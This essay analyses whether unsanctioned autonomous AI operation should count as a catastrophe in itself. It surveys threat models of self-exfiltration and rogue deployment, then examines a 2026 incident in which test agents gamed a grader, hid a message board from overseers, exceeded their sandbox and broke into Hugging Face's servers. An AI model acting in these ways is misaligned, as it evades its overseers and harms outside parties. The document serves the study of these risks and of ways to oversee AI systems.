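# Unsanctioned autonomous AI operation as a harm endpoint before any damage occurs

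## What it means to treat rogue operation as the harm itself

Unsanctioned autonomous operation, or rogue operation, occurs when an AI system runs persistently, on its own initiative, without its developer's authorization. For example, a language model might copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to a rented server and keep itself running there, or it might start an unmonitored copy of itself inside its developer's own data center and keep that copy running. Rogue operation is a form of loss of control, which includes every situation where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

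Analysts of AI risk have mostly worried about rogue operation because of what could follow, such as cyberattacks, weapons, or a slow accumulation of money and computers. Some researchers and policymakers now propose counting rogue operation as a catastrophe whatever the system does next. Under that view, an AI running on stolen computers for six months would already count as a catastrophe, even if it had hurt nobody.

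### Threat models and where they stop

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and with what outcome. A bank's might run from a stolen password to an emptied account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides a threat model into a hazard, an event and a harm. In one example, taken from a work of fiction, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is the AI making bioweapons and building drones, and the harm is human extinction. Most of the safeguards in that example come much earlier in the sequence, with developers halting work when their models came close to dangerous levels of automated research.

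The harm endpoint is the final outcome in an account of a risk, where the analyst stops and assigns a severity. Without an endpoint, analysts cannot estimate the risk, because they have no event to assign a probability to, and they cannot tell whether a safeguard worked.

Systems-safety engineers, who study how whole organizations and their machines fail, define a loss as any outcome that the stakeholders consider unacceptable, so the harm endpoint depends on who the stakeholders are. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this approach to frontier AI developers, with the companies and their executives as the stakeholders. Its list of losses includes loss of human control over internal infrastructure or code, alongside losses of revenue, reputation and legal standing, so losing that control counts as a loss even if no further damage follows. Other stakeholders,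 such as the patients of a hospital that an escaped AI might attack, would probably list different losses.

Older industries have not settled whether losing control is itself a harm. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, looked at how safety-critical sectors use the term "loss of control". In the nuclear sector, it can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source, even if the source has not yet made anyone ill.

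### One chain, link by link

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a threat model that can serve as a worked example. It concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

The chain begins with a model's disposition to act against its instructions, at least some of the time. Anthropic thought this unlikely to arise in Opus 4.6 without very unusual triggers. To act on the disposition, a model also needs an opportunity, such as an engineering job inside the company that brings it close to its own weights, and the skill to use that opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these ingredients propensity, opportunity and capability. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) also includes motive and capability, but its remaining factor is whether the model can keep up the behavior despite monitoring, which matters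 later in the chain.

In Anthropic's account, the operation starts when the model copies weights to an outside server and sets up scaffolding there, which is the software that lets a language model take one action after another. This takes fairly few actions, all of them highly suspicious, and the company can most easily step in at this point. In an internal variant, the model instead launches an instance of itself on the company's own machines, with reduced safeguards.

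Continuation is more demanding because an escaped copy has to buy or steal computing power while staying hidden. Anthropic judged this to be near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities, and saw a substantial risk that the copy would shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors.

Downstream damage comes last, if at all. Anthropic doesn't specify what form it would take and mentions a number of possible routes. The order isn't completely strict, because even a copy that fails to support itself leaves a set of weights on a poorly defended server, where criminals could take them.

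An analyst can set the endpoint at any of the later links, and the choice carries a good deal with it.

| Endpoint | What an assessor measures | What a developer would report | What counts as prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Whether a model can and would launch an unauthorized copy | Every launch, even one that fails within minutes | Guarding weights and computing power, monitoring agents |
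| Continuation | Whether the copy could hide, pay its way and survive attempts to stop it | Operations that lasted | Guarding and monitoring, plus fast detection and shutdown |
| Downstream damage | Whether the copy could turn its freedom into deaths, injuries or large losses | Incidents with victims or costs | All of these, plus defenses in the outside world, such as patched software |

Suppose that a rogue operation has a 10% chance of starting in a given year, that one in five of those that start lasts, and that one in a hundred of those that last does great damage. The yearly risk is then 10% if the endpoint is the start of an operation, 2% if it is continuation, and 0.02% if it is great damage. If software companies patch their products well enough to halve the chance that a lasting operation does great damage, the last figure falls to 0.01% and the other two don't change. Setting the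 endpoint at continuation therefore misses the benefit of the patches. But someone who tracks only damage could let the 2% grow for years without seeing the measured risk rise, as long as outside defenses keep pace.

Assessments from 2026 show the same effect with real models. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The bad outcome was therefore already within reach in early 2026 if the endpoint is the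 start of a rogue deployment, but not if it is robust continuation. Because rogue operation is persistent by definition, the proposal puts the endpoint at continuation, so it matters a great deal how long an operation must last to qualify.

Anthropic set the endpoint at damage, which affects how it assesses self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control). It lists the "limited stakes" of an escape among the factors that lower the risk, because even a successful escape would give Opus 4.6 relatively little potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm. It adds that the benefit of catching the model in the act arguably outweighs the damage the model would do by succeeding. This reasoning is sensible if an escape is a step toward something worse, but limited stakes would not be a mitigating factor if the escape were itself the catastrophe.

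Definitions of loss of control differ in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Neither definition requires that anyone be hurt, but both require more than rogue operation, since a runaway copy that engineers could quickly switch off would not meet either one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) places loss of control earlier, when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

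Other definitions include damage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) defines a power-seeking agent as one that escapes and gathers resources "in ways that lead to significant harm". Stix and colleagues grade events by persistence and severity, using economic impact as a proxy for both. Their lowest grade, "deviation", covers events below the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events. The AI that ran for six months and cost nobody anything would probably receive that grade.

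Sharing a definition does not settle whether rogue operation is itself the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition on the ground that it limits the scope to catastrophic and existential risks, but adds in a footnote that a situation beyond recovery will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

### Instrumental and terminal catastrophes

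Buck Shlegeris distinguished two kinds of catastrophe in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.) A terminal catastrophe is the end state that people wanted to avoid. An instrumental catastrophe is an event after which the situation is out of their control, so a terminal catastrophe is likely and much harder to prevent. His central example of the second kind is a rogue deployment, a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply, whether the AI or a person set it up.

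In that post, Shlegeris uses the word "catastrophe" on its own for the terminal kind, but mentions sometimes using it for an AI's escape from the data center as well. This wavering is understandable, because the post's examples of unacceptable end results include an AI amassing power and an AI building superintelligence, neither of which has necessarily injured anybody yet. The line between means and end depends partly on what one already finds intolerable.

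In these terms, the proposal treats an instrumental catastrophe as though it were a terminal one. It may go further, because an event is an instrumental catastrophe only if it makes disaster likely, and whether a rogue operation does so depends on the model. Anthropic estimates that an escaped Opus 4.6 would not have made disaster likely, but an endpoint that applies "whatever the system does next" would cover such an escape too. Supporters therefore have to explain either why the likelihood of disaster should not matter, or why nobody can estimate it well enough to rely on it.

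### From replication tests to risk assessments

The second of those answers has roots in 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed testing language models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined ARA as an agent's ability to make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve its own weights and software on new machines, and change strategy when a plan fails. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack on a volunteer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run the paper describes, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target.

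These tests measured ability alone. When a model refused a task, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the model continue. The ARA threshold did not require a model to escape, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted it to remain useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights. They cared about ARA because once a system can spread large numbers of copies outside human control, people have to consider what those copies might do with years of running time, which makes the risk much harder to bound. They still had damage in mind, including from bioweapons and ransomware, but their worry about risk that is hard to bound does not depend on any single example, and it is close to the reasoning behind the later proposal.

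Other groups split the idea into component tasks and tested those separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes Anthropic's variant as giving more weight to hacking and deceiving humans. The tasks in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, include signing up for a cloud account, passing an identity check with a fabricated document, and copying weights out under security measures of various strengths. The results for models up to mid-2025 were inconclusive. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results and rated the evidence "speculative".

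Later assessments moved from what a model can do in a test to what might happen inside the company that runs it. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on Anthropic's deployed models, which rated the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing to "later catastrophic outcomes" as very low but not fully negligible. The February 2026 report listed eight pathways, including self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment. In April, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview kept both pathways and referred to "later significantly harmful outcomes". In each of these reports, the AI's own action contributes to a harm that comes afterward. The main conclusions of METR's assessment instead concern the rogue deployment itself, and how easily an AI could start, hide or defend one. This approach lets an assessor study a rogue deployment without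 first predicting what follows, though it does not commit METR to calling the deployment a catastrophe.

By autumn the subject had spread beyond the specialist literature. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which it had rated very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September, recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, since tests through an external interface reveal little about how a company governs the agents it uses internally. On September 30 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The word "attacks" still placed the endpoint at damage rather than at unsanctioned operation. In *Chris Painter's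 testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

### Three strengths of the proposal

People who want rogue operation to "count" can mean quite different things by it.

On the catastrophe version, a rogue operation is itself a catastrophe, in the same severity class as the outcomes that risk assessments already treat as worst. The analysis stops at the operation and does not go on to any later damage. This is a claim about severity, so it needs an argument that a rogue operation is that bad.

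The red-line version holds that rogue operation must never happen. This is a rule of conduct, and one can accept it without accepting the claim about severity. Laws against drunk driving work the same way, forbidding every such trip even though not every trip ends in a death. The rule is in one respect stricter than the catastrophe version, because it allows no acceptable rate of rogue operation. Companies do accept small probabilities of catastrophe, as the phrase "very low but not negligible" shows.

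The reporting version only requires developers to tell an authority when a rogue operation occurs. It has made the most progress in law. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report. A supporter of this version can believe that most rogue operations will be minor, and may want them reported so that people can learn from minor incidents.

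Mistakes do more harm as the claim gets stronger. A needless report wastes some staff time, but a needless declaration of catastrophe could halt a company's work. A few such declarations would also add to the "crying wolf" problem that Stix and colleagues warn about, in which people stop believing in loss of control at all. It can therefore be reasonable to require a report when an operation starts, or even when an attempt fails, but an operation must have lasted before it is called a catastrophe.

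## What counts as unsanctioned, autonomous and persistent

Under any version of the proposal, someone will have to decide from server logs whether a rogue operation took place. They must establish whether anyone with the authority to permit the operation did so, whether the system or a person started it, and whether it lasted. If the operation was permitted, was started by a person, or did not last, the event was something else, such as a theft, a bug or a failed attempt.

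### Unsanctioned

The permission that counts is that of the developer, the company that trained the model. But a developer hardly ever approves a particular run. It lets other businesses (deployers) build products on the model or use it in their own systems, and they let users give it tasks. A user's approval therefore normally carries the developer's permission, as long as the task stays within what the developer and the deployer allow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out such an order, in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Text that a model writes or a tool returns has no authority unless someone in that order has delegated some to it. So an agent cannot authorize another agent unless it has been given the authority to do so, and a command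 hidden in a web page does not count as permission.

Permission passed down a chain can also end partway down. If a hospital cancels the scheduling job it gave an agent, the agent has no permission to continue, even if the developer's terms still allow scheduling. An employee also can't grant permission that the company has refused. But if the company's leadership approves a reckless run, that run is sanctioned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Such a release would not start out as a rogue operation, however badly it went, so reckless releases need a separate category.

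Whether an AI system that exceeds its permission counts as having no permission depends on what the permission covered. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, which are its authorizations to use them. Agents often do things they are able to do but not authorized to do. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. If every such breach cancelled the whole permission, rogue operations would be common and the term would not help identify catastrophes.

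It works better to separate rules about what an agent may do during a job from rules about where, for how long, with how much computing power and in how many copies it may run. A coding agent that edits a file its user put off limits has broken a rule inside a sanctioned job, and the user can still close the session. If the same agent uses part of the job's budget to start a second, unmonitored agent, the second agent has no permission to run at all. Shlegeris's post for Redwood Research describes nearly the same case, in which a model is given 100 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models) for a training job and instead uses them to run itself in unauthorized scaffolding.

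An investigator shows that an operation was unsanctioned by comparing what was running with what someone had approved. OpenAI describes a recorded agreement that would make this easy. It lists the tools an agent may use, the latest time it may run and the most it may spend. It must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new agreement. Any helper agents it starts must work under the same limits and obey the same stop requests. The document describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

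When the record doesn't show whether an action was authorized, the investigator needs a default. OpenAI prohibits hacking, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents unless somebody has explicitly allowed them. The same default suits the definition, because a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet has not considered whether the agent may rent servers. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists some of the traces to look for, including access to restricted software interfaces, newly acquired privileges and data sent out of the system to set up a lasting foothold.

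An operation can be unsanctioned even if the agent did not act in bad faith. A copy that an agent started because it misread its instructions is still running without permission. METR, by contrast, grades overreach by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond its user's intended scope, which makes sense in a study of motives. Signs of concealment, such as erased logs, are still useful evidence because they make an honest misreading less likely.

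### Autonomous

Everything an agent does can be traced back to some person's instruction, so the investigator has to ask whether a person chose this particular operation. If a user tells an agent to put a copy of itself on a second server, the user started that copy. If the user asks only for a finished analysis by Friday, and the agent rents a server and launches a copy to save time, the system started it. Uuk and colleagues describe "delegated control," in which a system acts on its prediction of what people would approve, without waiting for a command. If the system launches a copy on such a prediction, the system started it, even if the prediction is correct. If the user later approves the copy, it is an ordinary job from then on.

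Someone or something also has to keep the operation going by paying the bills, replacing expired passwords and restarting it after crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why people might direct an AI to undermine human control, including malice, a belief that less human control would be good, and emotional attachment to the system. Suppose someone with one of these motives puts an AI on a server with some money and walks away. Six months later the money has run out, the AI is earning its own, and no person is sustaining the operation. It would be odd to exclude this case because a person started it. The element should therefore require that the system sustains the operation, whether it started the operation itself or took it over from whoever did.

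People can help with an operation without making it less autonomous. An agent might pay a stranger to pass an identity check on its behalf. The stranger does not direct the operation and may not know that the client is an AI.

The evidence is the command history that led to the launch, the names on the accounts, the source of the payments, and any sign that a person logged in afterwards. A useful test is whether the operation would have stopped if every person involved had stopped helping. A criminal who wants to avoid blame has good reason to fake these traces so that a human operation looks like a machine's, and there may be few traces to check on a server the developer does not control.

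### Persistent

A minimum number of hours is a poor way to define persistence because running time doesn't reliably show what software has done. Shlegeris points out that a run limited to ten GPUs for one hour could still take thousands of unrestricted actions in sequence, all aimed at finding a way to set up something longer-lived. A badly built copy might hang for a week waiting for a web page to load.

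Continuing to run after the task ends is too easy a test of persistence. Programs often do this because nobody wrote code to stop them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much harder test for persistence, which is whether a system continues to operate despite attempts to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to new hardware or deterring the people who try. This is a sensible thing to measure in a model. As a test of whether an event has occurred, though, it oddly excludes an operation that runs for years unnoticed, because nobody has tried to shut it down.

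An operation can count as persistent once it has continued, without a person's help, through at least one event that ordinarily ends computing jobs, such as a machine restart, an expired password, an exhausted budget, or an administrator killing jobs that nobody claims. Examples include a copy that pays next month's server bill from its own earnings and one that comes back after a reboot because it had scheduled its own restart. Evidence of persistence includes start times, scheduled restarts, renewed leases, and a list of what was still running after a stop command. Logs on machines that the agent could not alter are much stronger evidence than the rest.

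This test is lenient toward careless companies. If nobody reviews running jobs and machines rarely restart, an operation could run for a long time without having to survive a review or restart, and so without counting as persistent. A regulator would probably want to add a fixed time limit to cover such cases.

Requiring persistence also leaves out some serious events. Shlegeris mentions that an AI might sabotage the alignment of its successors in a few actions, for example by tampering with their training data. This could take only minutes. It might well be worse than most rogue operations, but it is a different event with different safeguards, so a risk assessment should list it separately.

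### Inside and outside the company

A rogue operation can be internal, running on the developer's own machines, or external, running on anyone else's. Shlegeris suspected in 2024 that the internal kind might be the bigger problem. A company can make it hard to smuggle weights out by limiting how much data leaves the data center, but an agent already working inside the data center might be able to start an unmonitored copy with twenty lines of simple code. The company does know where internal copies are, though, and can shut down the whole data center if it has to.

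*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Under this definition, a company with an internal rogue operation has lost control of one job but still controls the building.

Where an operation runs doesn't affect whether it is rogue, but it affects which element is hard to prove. On a stranger's rented server, it is usually clear that a copy lacks permission, but the developer has no logs and may not know whether the copy is still running. In its own data center, the developer has logs but must find one unapproved job among thousands of approved ones.

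Some operations would be partly internal and partly external. The scaffolding could run on an outside machine and use a stolen access key to send requests to the developer's servers. The weights would stay on those servers, and the developer could end the operation by cancelling the key if someone noticed the misuse.

### Three neighboring definitions

Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment only by its missing safety measures, so his examples include thieves, hackers who run the model inside the company because they cannot get it out, executives who use it in a power struggle, and an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness. This is a good way to divide up the work of protecting a model, because the same security measures help in all these cases. The category is broader than rogue operation but does not include every case of it. For example, an agent might launch unapproved copies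 of itself through the company's normal, monitored channels and keep renewing them. This would be a rogue operation but not a rogue deployment, because the safety measures still apply to the copies.

METR's version, "without human knowledge or permission", is the closest of the three, but differs in including "knowledge". Read strictly, that word means a rogue deployment would end when an engineer discovered it, even if it kept running. METR cannot mean this, because it also asks whether a deployment could survive a high-priority effort to shut it down, and nobody makes such an effort against something they do not know about. Leaving knowledge out is simpler, because discovery changes what people can do about an operation, and perhaps how bad it is, but not whether it is unsanctioned.

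The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter standard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as the Singapore Consensus still does. The 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "extremely costly or impossible".

The change affects which cases count. If the only way to stop an AI were to switch off a country's networks, the path to regaining control would be clear but ruinous, so the new wording would apply and the old one might not. If engineers spend a week baffled by a copy that dies as soon as they close one account, they have no clear path that week, even though control turns out to be easy to regain. The newer wording is based on how costly control is to regain, which planners can use. *AI Loss of Control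 Incident Management* builds its whole scheme on this. "Extremely costly" cases call for response plans, which go as far as shutting down networks and power, while people can only prevent "impossible" ones.

Under either wording, an analyst has to predict how a struggle between people and the system would turn out. Rogue operation requires no such prediction, so it is easier to establish from records and also covers much milder events.

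### Hard cases

The table applies these definitions to one plain case and seven invented hard ones. Autonomy is the deciding criterion in four of the hard cases, which is awkward because logs are often least useful for establishing who is behind an operation.

| Case | Rogue operation? | Deciding element | Rogue deployment (Redwood Research) | Rogue deployment (METR) | Loss of control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) |
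|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself to a rented server and keeps itself running for six months | Yes | All present | Yes | Yes | Only if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain |
| Criminals run stolen weights | No | Autonomous | Yes | No | No |
| An employee runs the model in secret | No | Autonomous | Yes, if safety measures are off | No | No |
| An open-weight model spreads to a computer whose owner never agreed, and stays there | Yes | Unsanctioned | Unclear | Yes | Only if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain |
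| A user forgets to stop an agent | No | Autonomous | No | No | No |
| An agent obeys its user against the developer's terms | No | Autonomous | No, if safety measures still apply | No | No |
| An AI starts a process on the company's servers that ends after ten minutes | No | Persistent | Yes, if unmonitored | Probably | No |
| A copy of the weights sits idle | Not unless it has run | Persistent | No | No | No |

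Suppose that criminals steal a model, strip out its safety training and use it to write ransomware for three years. This use is unsanctioned and persistent, but it is not autonomous because people started it and keep it going, so it counts as theft. Chin and colleagues observe that control is relative, and that one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. Here the developer has lost control and the criminals have it. The police also have someone to arrest, unlike in a rogue operation. The case would become a rogue operation if the copy locked the criminals out and began to fund itself.

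An engineer secretly uses the company's model to trade shares, with monitoring switched off. The run is unsanctioned because the engineer has no power to authorize it on the company's behalf. It may continue for months, but it is still the engineer's operation. It becomes the system's operation if the engineer tries to end it and finds that it has moved to another machine.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the sensible reading of "outside its developer's authorization" is that the license passes the developer's authority to whoever runs the model. The developer has no idea who runs the model or why, so a literal reading would mean it had approved either everything or nothing in particular. A hobbyist who leaves an agent working overnight has therefore sanctioned it. If the agent copies itself to a neighbor's computer without the hobbyist asking it to, and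 is still there a month and several restarts later, it is a rogue operation because nobody with authority has allowed it. The developer may be unable to detect or stop it.

A user asks an agent to watch the price of flights to Lisbon, then goes by train and forgets about it. The agent checks prices every hour for a year. Running for so long after being forgotten does not make it a rogue operation, because the user started it and it does nothing to keep itself running. If the job had come with an end date, the permission would have lapsed on that day. An agent that ran past the date because of a bug would be unsanctioned but not autonomous. An agent that changed the date on its own would be both, and would become a rogue operation once it ran past the original deadline.

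Suppose a user has an agent run a phishing campaign, which the developer's terms forbid. The agent has no valid permission, but it is doing what a person wants, so this is misuse rather than autonomous operation. That classification doesn't reflect severity, since the campaign could easily hurt more people than a rogue operation that only mines cryptocurrency.

Suppose an agent assigned to fix a training job starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's servers, and the copy stops ten minutes later when the job's computing allowance runs out. The copy was unsanctioned and autonomous but not persistent. The company should treat it as an attempt at rogue operation and find out how it happened. If the copy had used that time to set up a restart that later worked, the ten minutes would count as the start of a rogue operation.

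An AI that copies its own weights to an outside server has self-exfiltrated, which is a serious security failure. But if nothing there is running the weights, there is no operation yet that could persist. Dormant copies left behind by an earlier operation are different. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that an AI under containment might hide dormant clones on scattered devices, and that people who relax containment before removing them will have to start over. Such a copy is part of the operation that made it, and that operation isn't over until the copy is gone.

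### The objection to the word "rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls “rogue” an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. A rogue is a person who has chosen to misbehave, so applying the word to software suggests that the software has motives and draws attention away from the people who built and connected it.

Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that a company obscures human responsibility when it announces that its agent went rogue. The announcement leaves out that people picked the model, wrote its instructions, connected it to tools, issued its passwords and decided which actions needed approval. One of Brinsa's examples is a coding agent that deleted a small company's production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

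This complaint is fair when applied to press statements but weaker against a definition. Investigators can call a train a runaway without implying that it has intentions, and they still ask who failed to set the brakes. "Rogue operation" can likewise name an event whose causes are still open. The definition even helps with Brinsa's problem, because showing that an operation was unsanctioned requires first establishing who had permitted what, which an investigation into responsibility also needs. The deleted database would not qualify, because the agent broke its rules while doing a job that people had given it, and the deletion took only nine seconds, so the operation was not persistent.

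The word "rogue" makes people imagine a villain, however it is defined, so "unsanctioned autonomous operation" is the safer term wherever there is room for it. "Rogue" also gives companies an easy excuse, so a company's own use of the label should count for little without the logs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do. Where he is right, the system was not acting on its own initiative, so the event was not a rogue operation.

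## The incidents of 2026 tested against the definition

Ferguson's claim about audit trails can be checked, because AI agents left several long ones in the summer of 2026. The longest comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents running on OpenAI's models carried out the break-in in July while taking a test of hacking skill.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

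In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities. From July 7 its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, none of which was supposed to reach the internet or communicate with the others.

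*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work at METR and one at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts and messages. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks began probing an internal store of software packages and found that they could leave one another messages in its folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

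The agents mostly seem to have been trying to get a passing grade. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they expected a second check on whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Hugging Face might hold the grader's code or records of earlier attempts, which would help them get past this check. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. The second figure is the closest these records come to showing that agents sought resources. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications closely.

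OpenAI's version of the test lacked the second check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. OpenAI reported that they executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

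Some of this work went through a sandbox a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that its platform was not compromised, and that the customer had left an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing their budgets running out. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. According to the company's later reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.

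### Who noticed, and when

Two intervals describe how people responded to an event like this. The detection lag is the time from the start of the operation until a responsible person knows of it, and the containment lag is the time from then until the operation stops.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion within two and a half days. When the company disclosed the attack on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which model had carried out the attack or who was operating that model.

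OpenAI also did not know of its involvement when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. While investigating that activity on July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Its detection lag was therefore about nine days, counting from the first extraction of data on July 11.

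In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity, and Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's servers. The August technical report clarifies that the July 19 alert concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and came six days after that attack had ended.

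There had been earlier signs. Agents in training first used the package store as a message board on May 12, and an internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it and created a lasting user account. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. A new board appeared the following day.

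OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board, or did not grasp its significance, when they dealt with the July outage. The detection lag for the message boards therefore depends on who counts as a responsible person. It was about two weeks if any employee who saw the activity counts, and nearly ten weeks if the person had to understand the problem and be able to halt the tests. The second reading is more useful because an observation helps containment only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it.

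### Was it a rogue operation?

OpenAI had approved the runs, but it had told each agent to attack one target by one route. An agent that computed its flag from published code was breaking a rule within a sanctioned job. Running programs on Hugging Face's servers, however, was unsanctioned, because it broke the limits on where the agents could operate.

Many of the agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. One paused because it had no authority to harm real systems outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, treating the message as authorization. The message did not authorize it, because no person had given the second agent any authority to pass on.

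No person had chosen the attack either. The audit trail contradicts Ferguson on this point, because it shows agents doing what their instructions had ruled out. But autonomy also depends on who sustained the operation, and the evidence on that is mixed. The agents found new credentials when they needed them, recruited one another, and left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. But OpenAI provided the computing power, and its researchers had launched the agents and set their budgets, without knowing what some of them were doing. When a large group of runs ended on July 12, the attack lost its leaders and faded.

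Persistence is harder to judge because it isn't obvious what has to persist. An individual agent did not continue after its run ended. Agents did continue through several waves of resets to their virtual computers, but these resets interrupted runs without ending them.

The shared project lasted longer than the agents in it. The agent that founded the main board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts that would report on the grader after the agents had stopped. Later in July, a new wave of agents found the board and adopted its conventions.

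If the whole group counts as one AI system, it survived after its members used up their budgets, which is one of the events listed in the persistence test. However, the test also requires survival without a person's help, and every recruit came from a run that OpenAI had started for its own purposes. Without those runs, only the old messages on the board would have remained. The attack on Hugging Face therefore fails the persistence test, though it comes closer than its short duration suggests.

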